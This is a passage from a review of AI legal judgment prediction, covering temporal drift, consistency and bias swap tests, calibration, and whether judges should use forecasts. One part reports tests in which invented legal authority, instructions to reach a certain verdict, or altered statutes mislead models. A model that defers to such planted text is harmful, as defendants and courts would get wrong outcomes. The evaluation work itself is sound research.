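Networks trained on pre-war cases scored between 0.112 and 0.272 lower on wartime cases than on pre-war ones. But the wartime cases were also harder to predict, since even networks trained on them scored only 0.56 to 0.60.

The last two columns give a fairer measure of the harm from outdated training, because both scores are for the same test cases. By this measure, outdated training lowered scores on wartime cases by 13 to 18 points. The legal versions lost 14 to 18 points, about the same as the general versions. Ovcharov reports that the legal versions degraded less, by 11 to 12 points against 20 to 27 for the general ones, but they started from lower scores.

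XLM-R Base showed no loss in the opposite direction. It scored 0.693 on pre-war cases after training on wartime ones, slightly above its 0.672 after training on pre-war ones. Ovcharov's explanation is that new law mostly adds to old law, so recent decisions still contain many of the older rules, while older decisions cannot contain the new ones. In support of this, the loss was largest for dismissed claims, and martial law had introduced new grounds for dismissal.

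A simple word-weighting classifier beat all four networks by a wide margin. It scored 0.865 when trained and tested on pre-war cases and 0.693 when trained and tested on wartime ones. The networks could process at most 512 word pieces, and XLM-R splits Ukrainian legal terms into three to five pieces each, so their input covered only a small part of many texts. The classifier used the full text, and Ovcharov mentions that it may have relied on phrases stating the outcome. Its advantage may therefore come partly from leakage.

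Word-weighting classifiers also did worse over time, losing 27.9 points between the same two periods in an earlier study by Ovcharov. The problem is therefore not limited to weak neural networks. However, the Ukrainian study did not test large language models such as GPT-4 or Claude, and losses might be much smaller in a country with no comparable upheaval.

Other papers contradict Ovcharov's further claim that the Swiss dataset and LexGLUE, a collection of legal tasks in English, use random splits. *ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) lists both among the works with chronological splits. It reports that the European human rights cases used in LexGLUE are split into training cases from 2001 to 2016 and test cases from 2017 to 2019. The Swiss dataset runs to 2020, but Niklaus and colleagues give 2014 as the last year of its training data, so the Swiss regional scores already include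 some effect of time. Ovcharov's criticism of random splits does apply to CAIL2018.

### How much retraining recovers

Training on newer cases was the most effective remedy in the Ukrainian study. Ovcharov took networks trained on pre-war decisions and trained them further on decisions from the middle period, then on wartime decisions. On wartime cases, XLM-R Base's score rose from 0.432 to 0.597 and XLM-R Large's rose from 0.416 to 0.606. Both kept or improved their scores on pre-war cases. The scores are averages of only two runs.

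The final scores are almost the same as the 0.603 and 0.591 scored by networks trained only on wartime cases. Retraining therefore recovered nearly all of the loss from outdated training, but it did not make the wartime cases themselves any easier. Including older cases in the training added little to the wartime scores, though it helped the networks stay accurate on older disputes.

Training order matters if old cases come last. When Ovcharov trained the networks in reverse date order, from wartime back to pre-war decisions, they lost 12 to 14 points on wartime cases. The experiment did not test shuffling all the cases together, which is the more usual alternative to date order.

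Santosh and colleagues compared training on cases in date order with training in mixed order, and date order was not reliably better. One task was to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the European Court would find violated. A network trained on all the cases in mixed order had a macro-F1 of 0.533, and one trained in date order had 0.524. Reusing stored older cases during date-order training raised the score to 0.559, but results varied so much between runs that the gain could be due to chance. In tests repeated over successive years, the averages were 0.514 for mixed order, 0.499 for date order and 0.518 for date order with the stored cases.

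The same study gives better evidence for using recent cases. Training on the newer half of the human rights cases gave a score of 0.523, compared with 0.477 for an equal amount of data from the older half. Training on both halves gave 0.533, so the older cases were still worth keeping.

Retraining cannot adapt a program to a new criminal law until courts have decided cases under it. Ovcharov's networks had 120,000 wartime decisions to train on, but a program used on the first defendants under a new law would have been trained only on decisions made under the old one.

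### Local cases and the text of the law

When Ovcharov trained XLM-R Base on Swiss appeals and then on pre-war Ukrainian cases, its score on wartime Ukrainian cases rose from 0.469 to 0.501. Its score on pre-war cases also rose, so the gap between the two periods remained about 0.21.

To account for regional differences, Wang and colleagues first trained a network on cases from all seven Chinese regions, then kept that shared part fixed and trained a separate final layer for each region. With BERT, the average error fell from 5.5 to 5.0 months for theft and from 8.1 to 7.5 months for intentional injury. Two of the other three networks also improved, but one got worse, with its error for theft rising from 6.2 to 8.0 months.

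They also tried to remove regional differences by training a network so that nobody could tell a case's region from the network's internal representation of it. This made the regional models agree more, but it increased the average error for all four networks. For theft, BERT's error rose from 5.5 to 7.8 months. If courts in different regions sentence differently, a program that ignores the region loses useful information, which would explain the higher error. A court would have to choose between predicting local practice accurately and encouraging uniform sentences across the country.

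One way to handle a new statute is to give the program its text, but the evidence on how much this helps comes mainly from legal question answering. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) built 1,670 questions from decisions of three Thai courts, covering 17 areas of law. They gave 13 language models the sections the court had applied, either as they stood on the date of the decision or as they stand now, and graded the answers from 0 to 10 by the rules of the Thai bar examination.

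Using the current text of an amended section instead of the right version lowered the score by an average of 0.25 points. The loss was 0.45 when the amendment had changed the rule itself, and there was no loss when it had changed only the wording. For repealed sections, which have no current text to supply, the loss was 0.79. These losses are modest on a ten-point scale.

An average of 0.45 can still include answers that are completely wrong. In one case from 2014, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age payment from the social security fund. The law did not allow siblings to inherit it until a 2015 amendment. A model correctly rejected the claim when given the 2014 version of the law, but wrongly accepted it when given the current version.

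Akarajaradwong and colleagues also let the models search for the law. Searching a collection limited to the law in force on the decision date recovered part of the loss, but only for models that used the search tool. Srivastava and colleagues report that, for bail cases, training with the text of the relevant statutes clearly improved on their baselines, but they did not test what happens when a statute changes.

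Chinese courts, like those of many countries, generally apply the law in force at the time of the offence unless a later law is milder, so the current text is not always the right one for a criminal case. In the embezzlement example, an official who took 20,000 yuan before the threshold rose would normally benefit from the new rule. If the threshold had fallen instead, the old rule would still protect an official who had taken less than the old minimum. A program would need both versions of the law and the date of the offence to get both cases right. CAIL2018 cannot be used to test this directly because it lacks dates and, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues found in an audit of 53 legal benchmarks, does not record which version of the law each court applied.

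## Whether the same case gets the same answer

Researchers can test a program's reliability without knowing the right answer to a case, which avoids the problem of doubtful labels. They run a case once, then run it again unchanged, reworded, or with a legally irrelevant detail changed. The answer should stay the same in all three tests. In a fourth test, they change a legally relevant fact, and the answer should change.

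Suppose a program predicts that a man named Wang will be convicted of theft and sentenced to eight months in prison. The table shows his case in all four tests. Under Article 264 of the Chinese Criminal Law, theft of a "fairly large" sum carries up to three years in prison, and theft of a "huge" sum carries three to ten years.

| Test | Text given to the program | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Defendant Wang sneaked into a house and stole wallets holding 2,600 yuan. | Theft, eight months |
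| Reword | The defendant, Wang, slipped into a home and stole wallets with 2,600 yuan in them. | Theft, eight months |
| Change an irrelevant detail | Defendant Wang, female, sneaked into a house and stole wallets holding 2,600 yuan. | Theft, eight months |
| Change a relevant fact | Defendant Wang sneaked into a house and stole wallets holding 200,000 yuan. | Theft, three to ten years |

Rewording a case can change its legal meaning. In everyday English, someone might say that Wang "robbed" the house, but robbery in law involves force or threats and carries a sentence of at least three years, so a program should change its answer if that word appeared. The fourth test is needed because a program that always answered "theft, eight months" would pass the other three.

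### Repeating and rewording the question

A conventional classifier normally gives the same case the same answer, because after training it does the same calculation on the same text every time. A large language model may not, because it usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable word. Even then, its answers can vary, possibly because different servers round numbers slightly differently.

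In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether language models give the same answer each time they are asked about the same case. They used 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had disagreed. A language model summarised the facts and each side's best arguments and changed the names. The researchers then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per case at temperature zero. They called a model unstable on a case if its 20 answers were not all the same. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. All three were unstable on 24 cases, ten of which involved criminal matters.

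The number of runs affects these percentages. If a model gives its less common answer 5% of the time, 20 runs will include both answers about 64% of the time, but two runs will do so only about 10% of the time. The cases were unusually hard, and the models agreed with the court only 46% to 54% of the time. Answers would probably be much more stable for a routine theft, but a judge is more likely to want help with a close case.

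Those models date from 2024. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model list the legal issues in 50 judgments twice under identical settings. The two lists matched with an F1 of 78.3%, compared with 88.1% for two human experts. However, the model was summarising decisions rather than predicting them. The closest to such a test for criminal-judgment prediction is the three runs of *ChJGBench*, but the published stability is for an average rather than answers to individual cases.

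A program that gives the same answer each time it reads the same text may still give a different answer when the case is reworded. For example, it could always predict eight months for one wording of Wang's case and always 12 for another. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade text, found that a model can improve on repetition tests while getting worse on rewording tests, or the reverse.

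### The first test suite for judgment prediction

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LJPCheck*, adapted a method from software engineering called functional testing, which checks specific behaviours one at a time. They chose 23 behaviours after reviewing earlier research and interviewing ten people, including a judge and two lawyers. The suite has 10,800 test cases, all criminal, of four types:

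- Minimum functionality tests are short cases written from a template, such as one very like Wang's.
- Invariance tests add, remove or replace a detail that should make no difference, such as the defendant's name or gender.
- Directional tests add or remove a fact that should make the sentence longer or shorter, such as a voluntary surrender.
- Real-case tests use unaltered cases of a difficult kind, such as those with several charges.

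The researchers trained five neural networks on a small part of CAIL2018, where they predicted between 72.5% and 87.2% of charges correctly. The table shows how often three of the networks failed tests on prison terms. A network failed an invariance test if its prediction changed by even one month, and a directional test if its prediction stayed the same, moved the wrong way or moved too far.

| Detail changed | Correct response | NeurJudge | Dependent-T5 | R-Former |
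|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Same term | 18.6% | 2.8% | 14.6% |
| Ethnicity | Same term | 22.1% | 4.4% | 17.8% |
| Location | Same term | 20.2% | 6.1% | 14.1% |
| Voluntary surrender | Shorter with surrender | 34.8% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| Victim's forgiveness | Shorter with forgiveness | 49.8% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Repeat offending | Longer for repeat offenders | 40.6% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Dependent-T5 was the most consistent of the three when gender or ethnicity changed, but it often failed to adjust correctly for a surrender. NeurJudge did better on surrender but also reacted more to irrelevant details. Zhang, Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks react to small differences in the text without distinguishing the legally relevant ones. A program that moved the term up or down at random would fail about half of the directional tests, so R-Former's results on them are no better than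 chance. Many of its failures may be cases where its prediction did not change.

R-Former was the most accurate network at predicting charges, scoring 87.2%, but it changed its answers more often than Dependent-T5, which scored 77.6%.

On the theft templates, the five networks got the charge wrong in 17% to 35% of cases and predicted a term outside the legal range in 18% to 32%. The templates included the phrase "sneaked into a house" to test whether the networks would predict illegal entry instead of theft. In one example, a network predicted 39 months for a theft of 2,600 yuan, three months more than the law allows. Training R-Former on nearly eight times as much data cut its rate of wrong charges on theft from 23.0% to 8.7%, but did not improve its response to forgiveness or repeat offending.

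All five predicted a punishment in 78% to 99% of real cases in which the court convicted the defendant but imposed none. They got the set of charges wrong in 33% to 67% of cases with several charges.

Two lawyers reviewed the generated test cases and accepted 89.5% and 91.3% of them. If the faulty cases stayed in the suite, they could explain some of the lower failure rates, but not rates of 50% or more. The networks are older than today's large language models, so the failure rates do not describe current systems.

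### Swapping facts about the defendant

A swap test changes one fact about a person and keeps everything else the same. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Chinese criminal cases. For each characteristic, they replaced the value stated in the judgment with an alternative, such as "female" for "male". They gave the model each version in a separate query so that it could not compare them. They left out offences for which the characteristic matters legally, as occupation does in bribery cases.

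Researchers produced 177,100 versions of 1,100 judgments, varying 65 characteristics, and ran them on 16 language models. At temperature zero, altering a characteristic changed the answer in roughly 15% to 18% of judgments. This alone does not show discrimination, because some of those answers might also have changed if the researchers had repeated the same question.

To separate bias from random variation, the researchers tested whether changing a characteristic consistently moved the predicted sentence in one direction across versions of the same cases. Of the 96 values tested, about five would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Fourteen of 15 models had more significant results than chance would explain. Where gender had an effect, the models generally predicted shorter sentences for women, and where household registration had an effect, they tended to predict longer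 sentences for people registered in rural areas. Research on human courts has found both patterns.

Statistical significance does not measure how many months a characteristic added to a sentence. The models were also poor at sentencing, with an average error of about 65 months. Most were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models. However, neither newer nor larger models in the study were less biased.

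In *JUDICIOUS*, Dai and Lin (2025) tested only charge prediction. They started with 550 criminal cases, 55 of them real and the rest written by language models, and added descriptions of the defendant's age, gender, sexual orientation, wealth or appearance. They kept ages between 18 and 75 because Chinese law treats younger and older defendants differently. Including the original cases, they ran 7,700 test cases on six models.

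Most descriptions changed the share of correct charges by less than three percentage points, and age changed it by at most 1.6 points. The exception was Lawyer-LLaMA, a legal model whose share fell by 57 points when the text described the defendant as pretty.

Results for individual cases changed more than the average did. Dai and Lin recorded whether the predicted charge in each case was correct, too serious, too light or something else, and compared the results before and after adding the description. When the description said that the defendant was poor, the share of correct charges from Llama2-Chinese changed by only about two points. But the model was getting different cases right, and the agreement between its two sets of results, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.20.

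Some of this may have come from adding any text at all, regardless of its content. For ChatGLM4, kappa was 0.74 when the added text described poverty, 0.80 when it described wealth, and still only 0.81 when it described an average income. A better test would also add a neutral sentence and repeat the original case, to show how much the answers vary when the defendant's background stays the same.

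Region is harder to test because location can matter legally. In LJPCheck, removing or adding the location changed the predicted charge in 1.5% to 7.6% of cases and the predicted prison term in 6.1% to 20.2%. But Chinese provinces set different thresholds for a "huge" sum. Moving a fraud of 50,000 yuan from Hunan to another province could properly change the sentence, so a fair test has to use a case that falls in the same legal range in both places.

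### Accurate but unfair, or fair but inaccurate

Suppose courts have always given men 12 months and women 10 for the same kind of theft. A program that predicts these sentences matches every label, but it is unfair because its prediction changes when only the defendant's gender is swapped. Predicting 11 months for everyone would remove that unfairness, but every prediction would be off by a month.

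Hu, Xue and colleagues found signs of this conflict, as the more accurate models also tended to be more biased. They suggest that models become more accurate by learning patterns from real judgments, including unfair ones. They also found that models whose answers were more random showed fewer significant biases, probably because random variation can hide consistent differences. Making a model's answers more random could therefore improve its result on a bias test without making it fairer to defendants.

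Equal treatment in a swap test is also different from equal accuracy. If the court gave everyone 150 months, a program that predicted 100 months for men and 200 for women would be off by 50 months for both, so an audit that compared only the size of the errors would not detect the difference in treatment.

### Changes that should alter the answer

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, combined tests where the answer should stay the same with tests where it should change. They built 8,000 short cases from criminal-law fact patterns and asked for the applicable articles of law. In Wang's case, for example, the theft would become fraud if he had tricked the owner into handing over the wallets, and he would have had no intent to steal if he had honestly believed the wallets were his own.

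The researchers compared GPT-5.2 used directly with LexGuard, a system they built on the same model. LexGuard turns articles of law into logical conditions. One copy of the model gathers facts that support liability, another gathers facts for the defence, and a separate program checks which articles' conditions those facts satisfy.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed when it should | 0.743 | 0.835 |
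| Correctness of the articles after such a change | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Answer unchanged after a misleading addition | 0.057 | 0.260 |
| F1 after a misleading addition | 0.401 | 0.559 |

The first measure counts any change as a success, even a change to the wrong article, so the second better reflects legal accuracy. In cases where one of several similar articles applied, GPT-5.2 picked exactly the right articles 58.6% of the time and LexGuard 88.7%. GPT-5.2's usual mistake was to leave out the correct article.

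The third row measures the effect of attempts to manipulate the model, such as invented legal authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict, not the effect of ordinary rewording. An answer counted as changed even if the model only added one article to an otherwise identical list. The F1 of 0.401 shows that some answers were still partly right. Even with LexGuard, only about a quarter of the answers stayed the same. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2.

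### Deference to a misleading source

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) studied how models react to altered legal sources. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU laws repeal, correct or extend one another. None of the questions is about the outcome of a criminal case. Models answered with no source, with the correct texts, and with texts in which the researchers had changed dates, scope or other details to suggest a wrong answer.

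| Model | No source | Correct source | Altered source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing among the four options would score 25%. Gemini answered 70.5% of the questions correctly without a source text but only 14.0% with an altered one, so the altered text must have changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at least 56.5% of the questions. The larger models scored highest with correct texts but were also among the most easily misled by altered ones.

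The instructions allowed the models to disregard a text that seemed misleading, but they rarely did so successfully. They had no way to look up the original statute, and a lawyer who received a convincing forgery might make the same mistake. In a criminal case, a program that reads the parties' submissions might accept an invented rule cited by Wang's lawyer, such as one saying that theft below 5,000 yuan is not a crime.

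A model whose answers don't change in response to arguments is not necessarily better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some small models were hard to persuade, apparently because they had trouble evaluating competing arguments. Larger models that were hard to persuade seemed to have reached their own answer to the question.

### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

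Calibration is the match between a program's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a program gives 90% confidence to each of 100 predicted charges and 90 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are correct, it is overconfident, and a judge who relied on the stated figure would trust it too much.

Researchers usually group predictions by confidence and calculate:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of predictions in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

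Suppose a program makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and makes another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, an average gap of 7.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

No such measurement seems to exist for charges or prison terms in criminal cases. The closest recent one is in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* by Saka (2026), who works for a legal AI company. Two models estimated the probability that the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 200 cases; it had found one in half of them. The calibration error was 0.158 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.205 for GPT-5.5, so a judge could not rely on their probabilities as stated.

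Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. The court found a violation in 89.8% of cases in the full test set. When Saka built a similar rate into a method for combining evidence and tested it on the balanced sample, the error rose to about 0.46 for both models. Similarly, a program tuned on defendants who are nearly all guilty would overestimate the probability of guilt in a group with more innocent people.

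Confidence estimates could help a court decide which predictions need closer review, but accuracy does not show how good those estimates are. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) compared several ways of estimating confidence for the same network on human rights cases. The network's macro-F1 was 56.8 with every method, but a measure of how many errors remain after the least certain predictions are set aside ranged from 8.75 to 19.96, where lower is better.

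A model's high confidence may also be inappropriate when judges disagree. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) therefore compares a model's probabilities with the judges' votes. If four of seven judges found a violation, the ideal predicted probability of a violation by this standard would be 57%, even though the recorded outcome is "violation".

Leaving uncertain cases to an unaided judge can also create unequal treatment. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that cases involving women and people from racialised communities may be uncertain more often because the training data represent these groups poorly. Whether this would harm them depends on how well judges decide without the program.

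### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

A language model can explain its prediction, but a plausible explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found none of the legal analyses unsound, because they differed only in how they weighed the arguments. A judge who saw only one answer could not tell from it that another run could have argued the other side equally convincingly.

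The reasons and the answer sometimes do not match. For example, OBJECTION, the system with a defence-lawyer role, generated reasoning that the conduct was an offence and then gave the answer "not guilty".

Zhang, Huang and colleagues left explanations out of LJPCheck because most of the systems produced none and nobody could define a single correct explanation for comparison. A swap test could check explanations without one. If changing Wang's gender changes the predicted sentence but both explanations mention only the 2,600 yuan, they have left out something that affected the prediction. Neither LJPCheck nor the two later swap studies made this check. Dai and Lin suggest that future tests should require models to give reasons, which would make the check possible.

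## What a prediction can tell a judge, and what its errors cost a defendant

Judges have to give reasons for their decisions. A judge who sentences Wang to eight months for theft might write that he entered a house, took 2,600 yuan and later confessed. Wang's lawyer can dispute each point, and an appeal court can check whether the law makes it relevant. If the judge wrote only that a program with 90% accuracy had predicted eight months, neither the lawyer nor the appeal court would have anything to examine.

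Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, base their argument against such programs on this difference. They accept that judges look at their colleagues' decisions, and with good reason, since similar cases should end in similar ways. But they deny that a prediction alone provides this information. In their view, a system can help with an individual case only if it gives a legal justification, and the judge should then weigh the justification and ignore the prediction.

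### From a test score to one defendant

Bex and Prakken's argument is about the probability that an arbitrary competent judge would decide X in a case, given that the system predicted X. They call this the decision probability, Pr(X | "X").

Suppose a system predicted "guilty" in 100 test cases and the courts convicted in 85 of them. That 85% rate applies to future "guilty" predictions as a group only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the system was right for the right reasons. Even then, a judge can treat 85% as the chance that a colleague would convict a particular defendant only if the judge knows nothing relevant about the case except the prediction.

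Judges always know more than that. Prakken (2024), in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, uses the example of Claudia, who is Italian. If 98% of Italians eat pasta every week, one might estimate a 98% chance that she does. That estimate no longer applies once one learns that she has a pasta allergy. Similarly, a judge who knows that Wang returned the wallets an hour later can't rely on a success rate for theft cases in general.

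Researchers could calculate the success rate for narrower groups, such as first offenders who returned what they stole, but Bex and Prakken argue that such groups soon become too small for a reliable figure and that choosing them requires a legal judgment about which facts matter. The system's stated probability doesn't solve the problem either, because a system can assign a high probability to a wrong prediction.

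Although 85% is the wrong figure for the case, the prediction may still be useful. A judge who expected most colleagues to acquit might reasonably become less sure on learning that a good system predicted a conviction. But the judge can't know how much less sure to be, because the prediction may reflect something the judge missed, or the system may just lack facts that the judge has.

An average error in months has the same weakness. Suppose one program is five months off for each of ten defendants, and another is one month off for nine of them and 41 months off for the tenth. Both have an average error of five months. A judge who sees a prediction from the second program can't tell from the average whether it is off by one month or 41. Even a one-month error can matter a great deal. Chinese law allows courts to suspend prison terms of up to three years, so a recommendation of 37 months instead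 of 36 would rule out suspension.

### Whether forecasts could still improve decisions

One objection draws an analogy with medicine, where a doctor may have good reason to consult a program that recognises skin cancer better than people do. Bex and Prakken answer that the doctor and the program perform the same task, and that examining the cells shows which was right. They argue that a judge decides a case, whereas a prediction system forecasts the decision. A forecast that matches a wrongful conviction therefore counts as correct.

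Even so, a model that imitates judges can sometimes do better than the judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools, describes Kleinberg and colleagues' study of US bail decisions. In simulations, a model trained to predict the judges' decisions, not the defendants' behaviour, reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it kept what their decisions had in common and dropped their reactions to irrelevant details. But the researchers could make this comparison only because bail decisions, unlike sentences, have a later outcome to check, mainly whether the defendant failed to appear in court.

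In a companion paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken consider a judge who would make fewer mistakes in the long run by always following a system than by studying each case. When a bank grants loans, it aims to limit its total losses, even if it sometimes refuses a customer who would have repaid. If courts had the same kind of aim, and research proved that following the system reduced mistakes, Bex and Prakken would see no principled objection to following it. They think, however, that court procedure is mainly meant to do justice in the individual case. A higher accuracy score can't settle this part of the dispute, because it is about the purpose of courts.

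Defenders of prediction can reply that courts often fail to provide individual justice now. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) reports experiments in which experienced legal professionals' sentences moved towards a proposed term even when they had thrown dice to set it. Psychologists call this anchoring. A figure based on thousands of judgments would surely be a better anchor than dice.

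Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, who study anchoring in judges, write on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that sentencing guidelines can limit the influence of irrelevant numbers. A review quoted by Palo Alto University suggests giving decision-makers a meaningful figure, such as the average damages awarded in similar cases. A lawyer can read a guideline, or look up the cases behind an average and argue that the client's case is different, which a bare prediction doesn't allow.

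Language models may also be more consistent than judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared several models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and found that the models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. But to treat defendants alike, a system must also recognise which cases are alike. Bex and Prakken point out that a small difference in wording can be legally decisive and that very different texts can describe the same offence.

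A more modest proposal is to let judges decide first, then use the system to flag unusual sentences for review. *Comparing AI and Human Judges* found a strong correlation between models' sentences and real ones, and suggests using models to identify inconsistencies. This use mostly avoids the argument about individual cases, because a flag is only a reason to reread the file. Suppose 20 of 1,000 draft sentences contain a mistake, and a system flags 50 drafts, including 10 of those 20. One in five flagged drafts would then contain a mistake, compared with about one in 95 of the rest. Rereading the 50 would be worthwhile, even though most of them were sound.

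Bex and Prakken still oppose showing judges bare predictions, and Medvedeva and McBride reject using them to check whether a proposed decision matches the forecast. They worry that predictions would put pressure on judges. Prakken quotes a Dutch judge who said in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain why they deviated from a prediction, and would have a problem if they did so too often. A judge in that position might choose the predicted term just to avoid a flag. The proposal is therefore reasonable only if judges can dismiss a flag without having to defend themselves and a test has shown that flagged sentences contain more mistakes than others.

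### Forecasting a court and checking a document

In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan explain why forecasting a court's decision is harder to evaluate than many other legal uses of AI. They ask whether a task has a clear correct answer and whether the system has the information to find it. Sorting requests for legal help by area of law usually meets both conditions, because the request contains the relevant information and lawyers can label the category. A legal filing has no single correct version, because good lawyers may choose different strategies.

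A forecast of a court decision can be checked against the actual outcome, but the system lacks much of what produces that outcome. The available documents may omit part of the context, and the result may depend on how a particular judge interprets the arguments. Benchmarks such as CAIL2018 take their facts from finished judgments, which makes forecasting look like classifying cases that have already been decided.

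Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan say prediction systems should not make decisions or give final recommendations to a decision-maker. They are more favourable to tools that check documents for specific errors. The US Social Security Administration uses one that can detect when a decision denying benefits does not address one of the applicant's medical claims. The claim and the decision contain all the information required, and an official can confirm the omission by reading them.

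A similar tool for criminal courts could flag that a draft judgment mentions a voluntary surrender but does not discuss it when setting the sentence. This would be more useful than a warning that a 24-month sentence is unusual, because the judge would know what to check. It would also fit the duty to give reasons, since it would direct the judge to a missing one.

Researchers used to test more often whether legal software improved people's decisions. Prakken cites Tessec, a Dutch system for social benefit cases that applied legal rules rather than predicting decisions. After it was introduced, the number of cases with errors fell from 34 of 50 to 18 of 50. Other changes at the same time could explain part of the improvement, but the study measured errors in the decisions themselves, which mattered to applicants.

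When Bex and Prakken wrote in 2021, text-based systems could usually offer only statistical links between words and outcomes. Current language models can write a legal justification, which seems to meet the demand for one, but a judge still has to check whether it is sound. The same model may be able to write a convincing justification for the opposite result, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found. Legal experts would have to assess the justifications separately, because a high score for predicted outcomes doesn't show that they are good.

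### What kind of accuracy each use needs

The same prediction system could replace a judge's decision, recommend a sentence, flag an unusual one or help the defence plan its case, and each use needs a different kind of accuracy.

| Use | Information available | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the decision | The evidence and both sides' arguments | Correct findings on guilt, a lawful sentence and sound reasons in each case |
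| Recommending a sentence | The judge's findings after a conviction | Small errors for every type of case, with no general tendency towards harshness or leniency |
| Flagging an unusual sentence | A draft judgment | More mistakes among flagged sentences than among the rest, and few serious mistakes missed |
| Informing the defence | The charge and the evidence disclosed so far | Realistic probabilities and a range of likely sentences |

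Accuracy on charges helps little with any of these uses except the last. A program that replaced the judge would need a low false guilty rate, which nobody can measure on a dataset without acquittals. When a program recommends a sentence, its largest errors matter more than its average error, because a judge may not recognize a case the system handles badly.

The defence is the only user for whom agreement with past courts is the right standard, because a defence lawyer needs to know what the court will probably do, even if the court would be wrong. If judges in a district tend to convict on weak identification evidence, a forecast that reproduces this tendency is a useful warning to the lawyer but would be a bad guide for the judge.

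Even the defence needs more than a single predicted outcome. Suppose a prosecutor offers a sentence of 12 months for a guilty plea. A prediction of "guilty, 14 months" makes the offer look attractive, but the client also needs to know the chance of an acquittal and how much sentences vary. If the system overstates the chance of conviction, an innocent client may plead guilty. Medvedeva and McBride note that lawyers rarely give a "win or lose" answer, and usually warn that the court may reject the client's account or that new issues may arise. Prakken thinks forecasts might help litigants where a stable set of legal features describes the cases, there are enough data, and the system can ask the user questions.

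### Errors with unequal costs

Suppose two programs each classify 100 defendants as guilty or not guilty with 95% accuracy. The first labels one innocent person guilty and four guilty people not guilty, while the second labels four innocent people guilty and one guilty person not guilty. If a wrongful conviction counts ten times as much as a wrongful acquittal, the first program's errors add up to 14 (10 + 4) and the second's to 41 (40 + 1).

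The weights also affect how sure a program should be before it outputs "guilty". If p is the probability that the defendant is guilty and a wrongful conviction is k times as bad as an undue acquittal, "guilty" has the lower expected cost only when:

p > k / (k + 1)

If the two errors are weighted equally, the threshold is 50%. It rises to about 91% if the worse error is weighted ten times as heavily as the other, and to about 99% if it is weighted 100 times as heavily. A classifier that picks the more probable of two verdicts uses the 50% threshold, so it weights the two errors equally, even if its developers didn't intend that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about risk tools, arguing that choosing a threshold requires a value judgment that can't be made from data alone. The formula doesn't replace the criminal standard of proof, and it works only if the stated probabilities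 are well calibrated.

An excessive prison term is harder to put on this scale. A guilty man who gets 24 months instead of 12 and an innocent man who gets 12 months each wrongly lose a year, but the innocent man also has a criminal record for something he did not do. No number of extra months is obviously equal to that. Errors can also harm people other than the defendant, since a wrongful acquittal may leave a victim without redress and allow an offender to harm someone else.

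The errors also differ in whether a court can correct them. An appeal court can shorten a term, but it can't give back the months already served. The five men wrongly convicted of murder in Anhui waited 19 years for a court to clear them. In the United States, prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal, so a wrongful acquittal is usually final. A single average over all these errors depends on choices about how serious each one is, even if the benchmark has no stated weights.

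### How far people follow a system's advice

A judge who catches a system's mistakes could prevent these harms. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether laypeople, rather than judges, catch such mistakes. In the first experiment, 150 participants read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. They rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high, and also saw a supposed AI system's rating, which was wrong in the third case.

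Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the wrong rating, 66.2% got it right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. But when the first group then saw the rating and had to confirm or change their answer, the share who were right fell to 43.2%.

Only 25 of the 150 participants gave the same wrong rating as the system, but another 67 chose "medium". The wrong advice mostly made people unsure about cases they could have judged correctly alone. Counting only how often judges copy a system would miss this effect.

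A second experiment with 260 people used nine cases and a guilt scale from 0 to 100. When the statements indicated innocence, people who judged before seeing a rating gave an average of 18.1, while those who first saw a wrong rating gave an average of 28.2. Correct advice improved judgments in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second.

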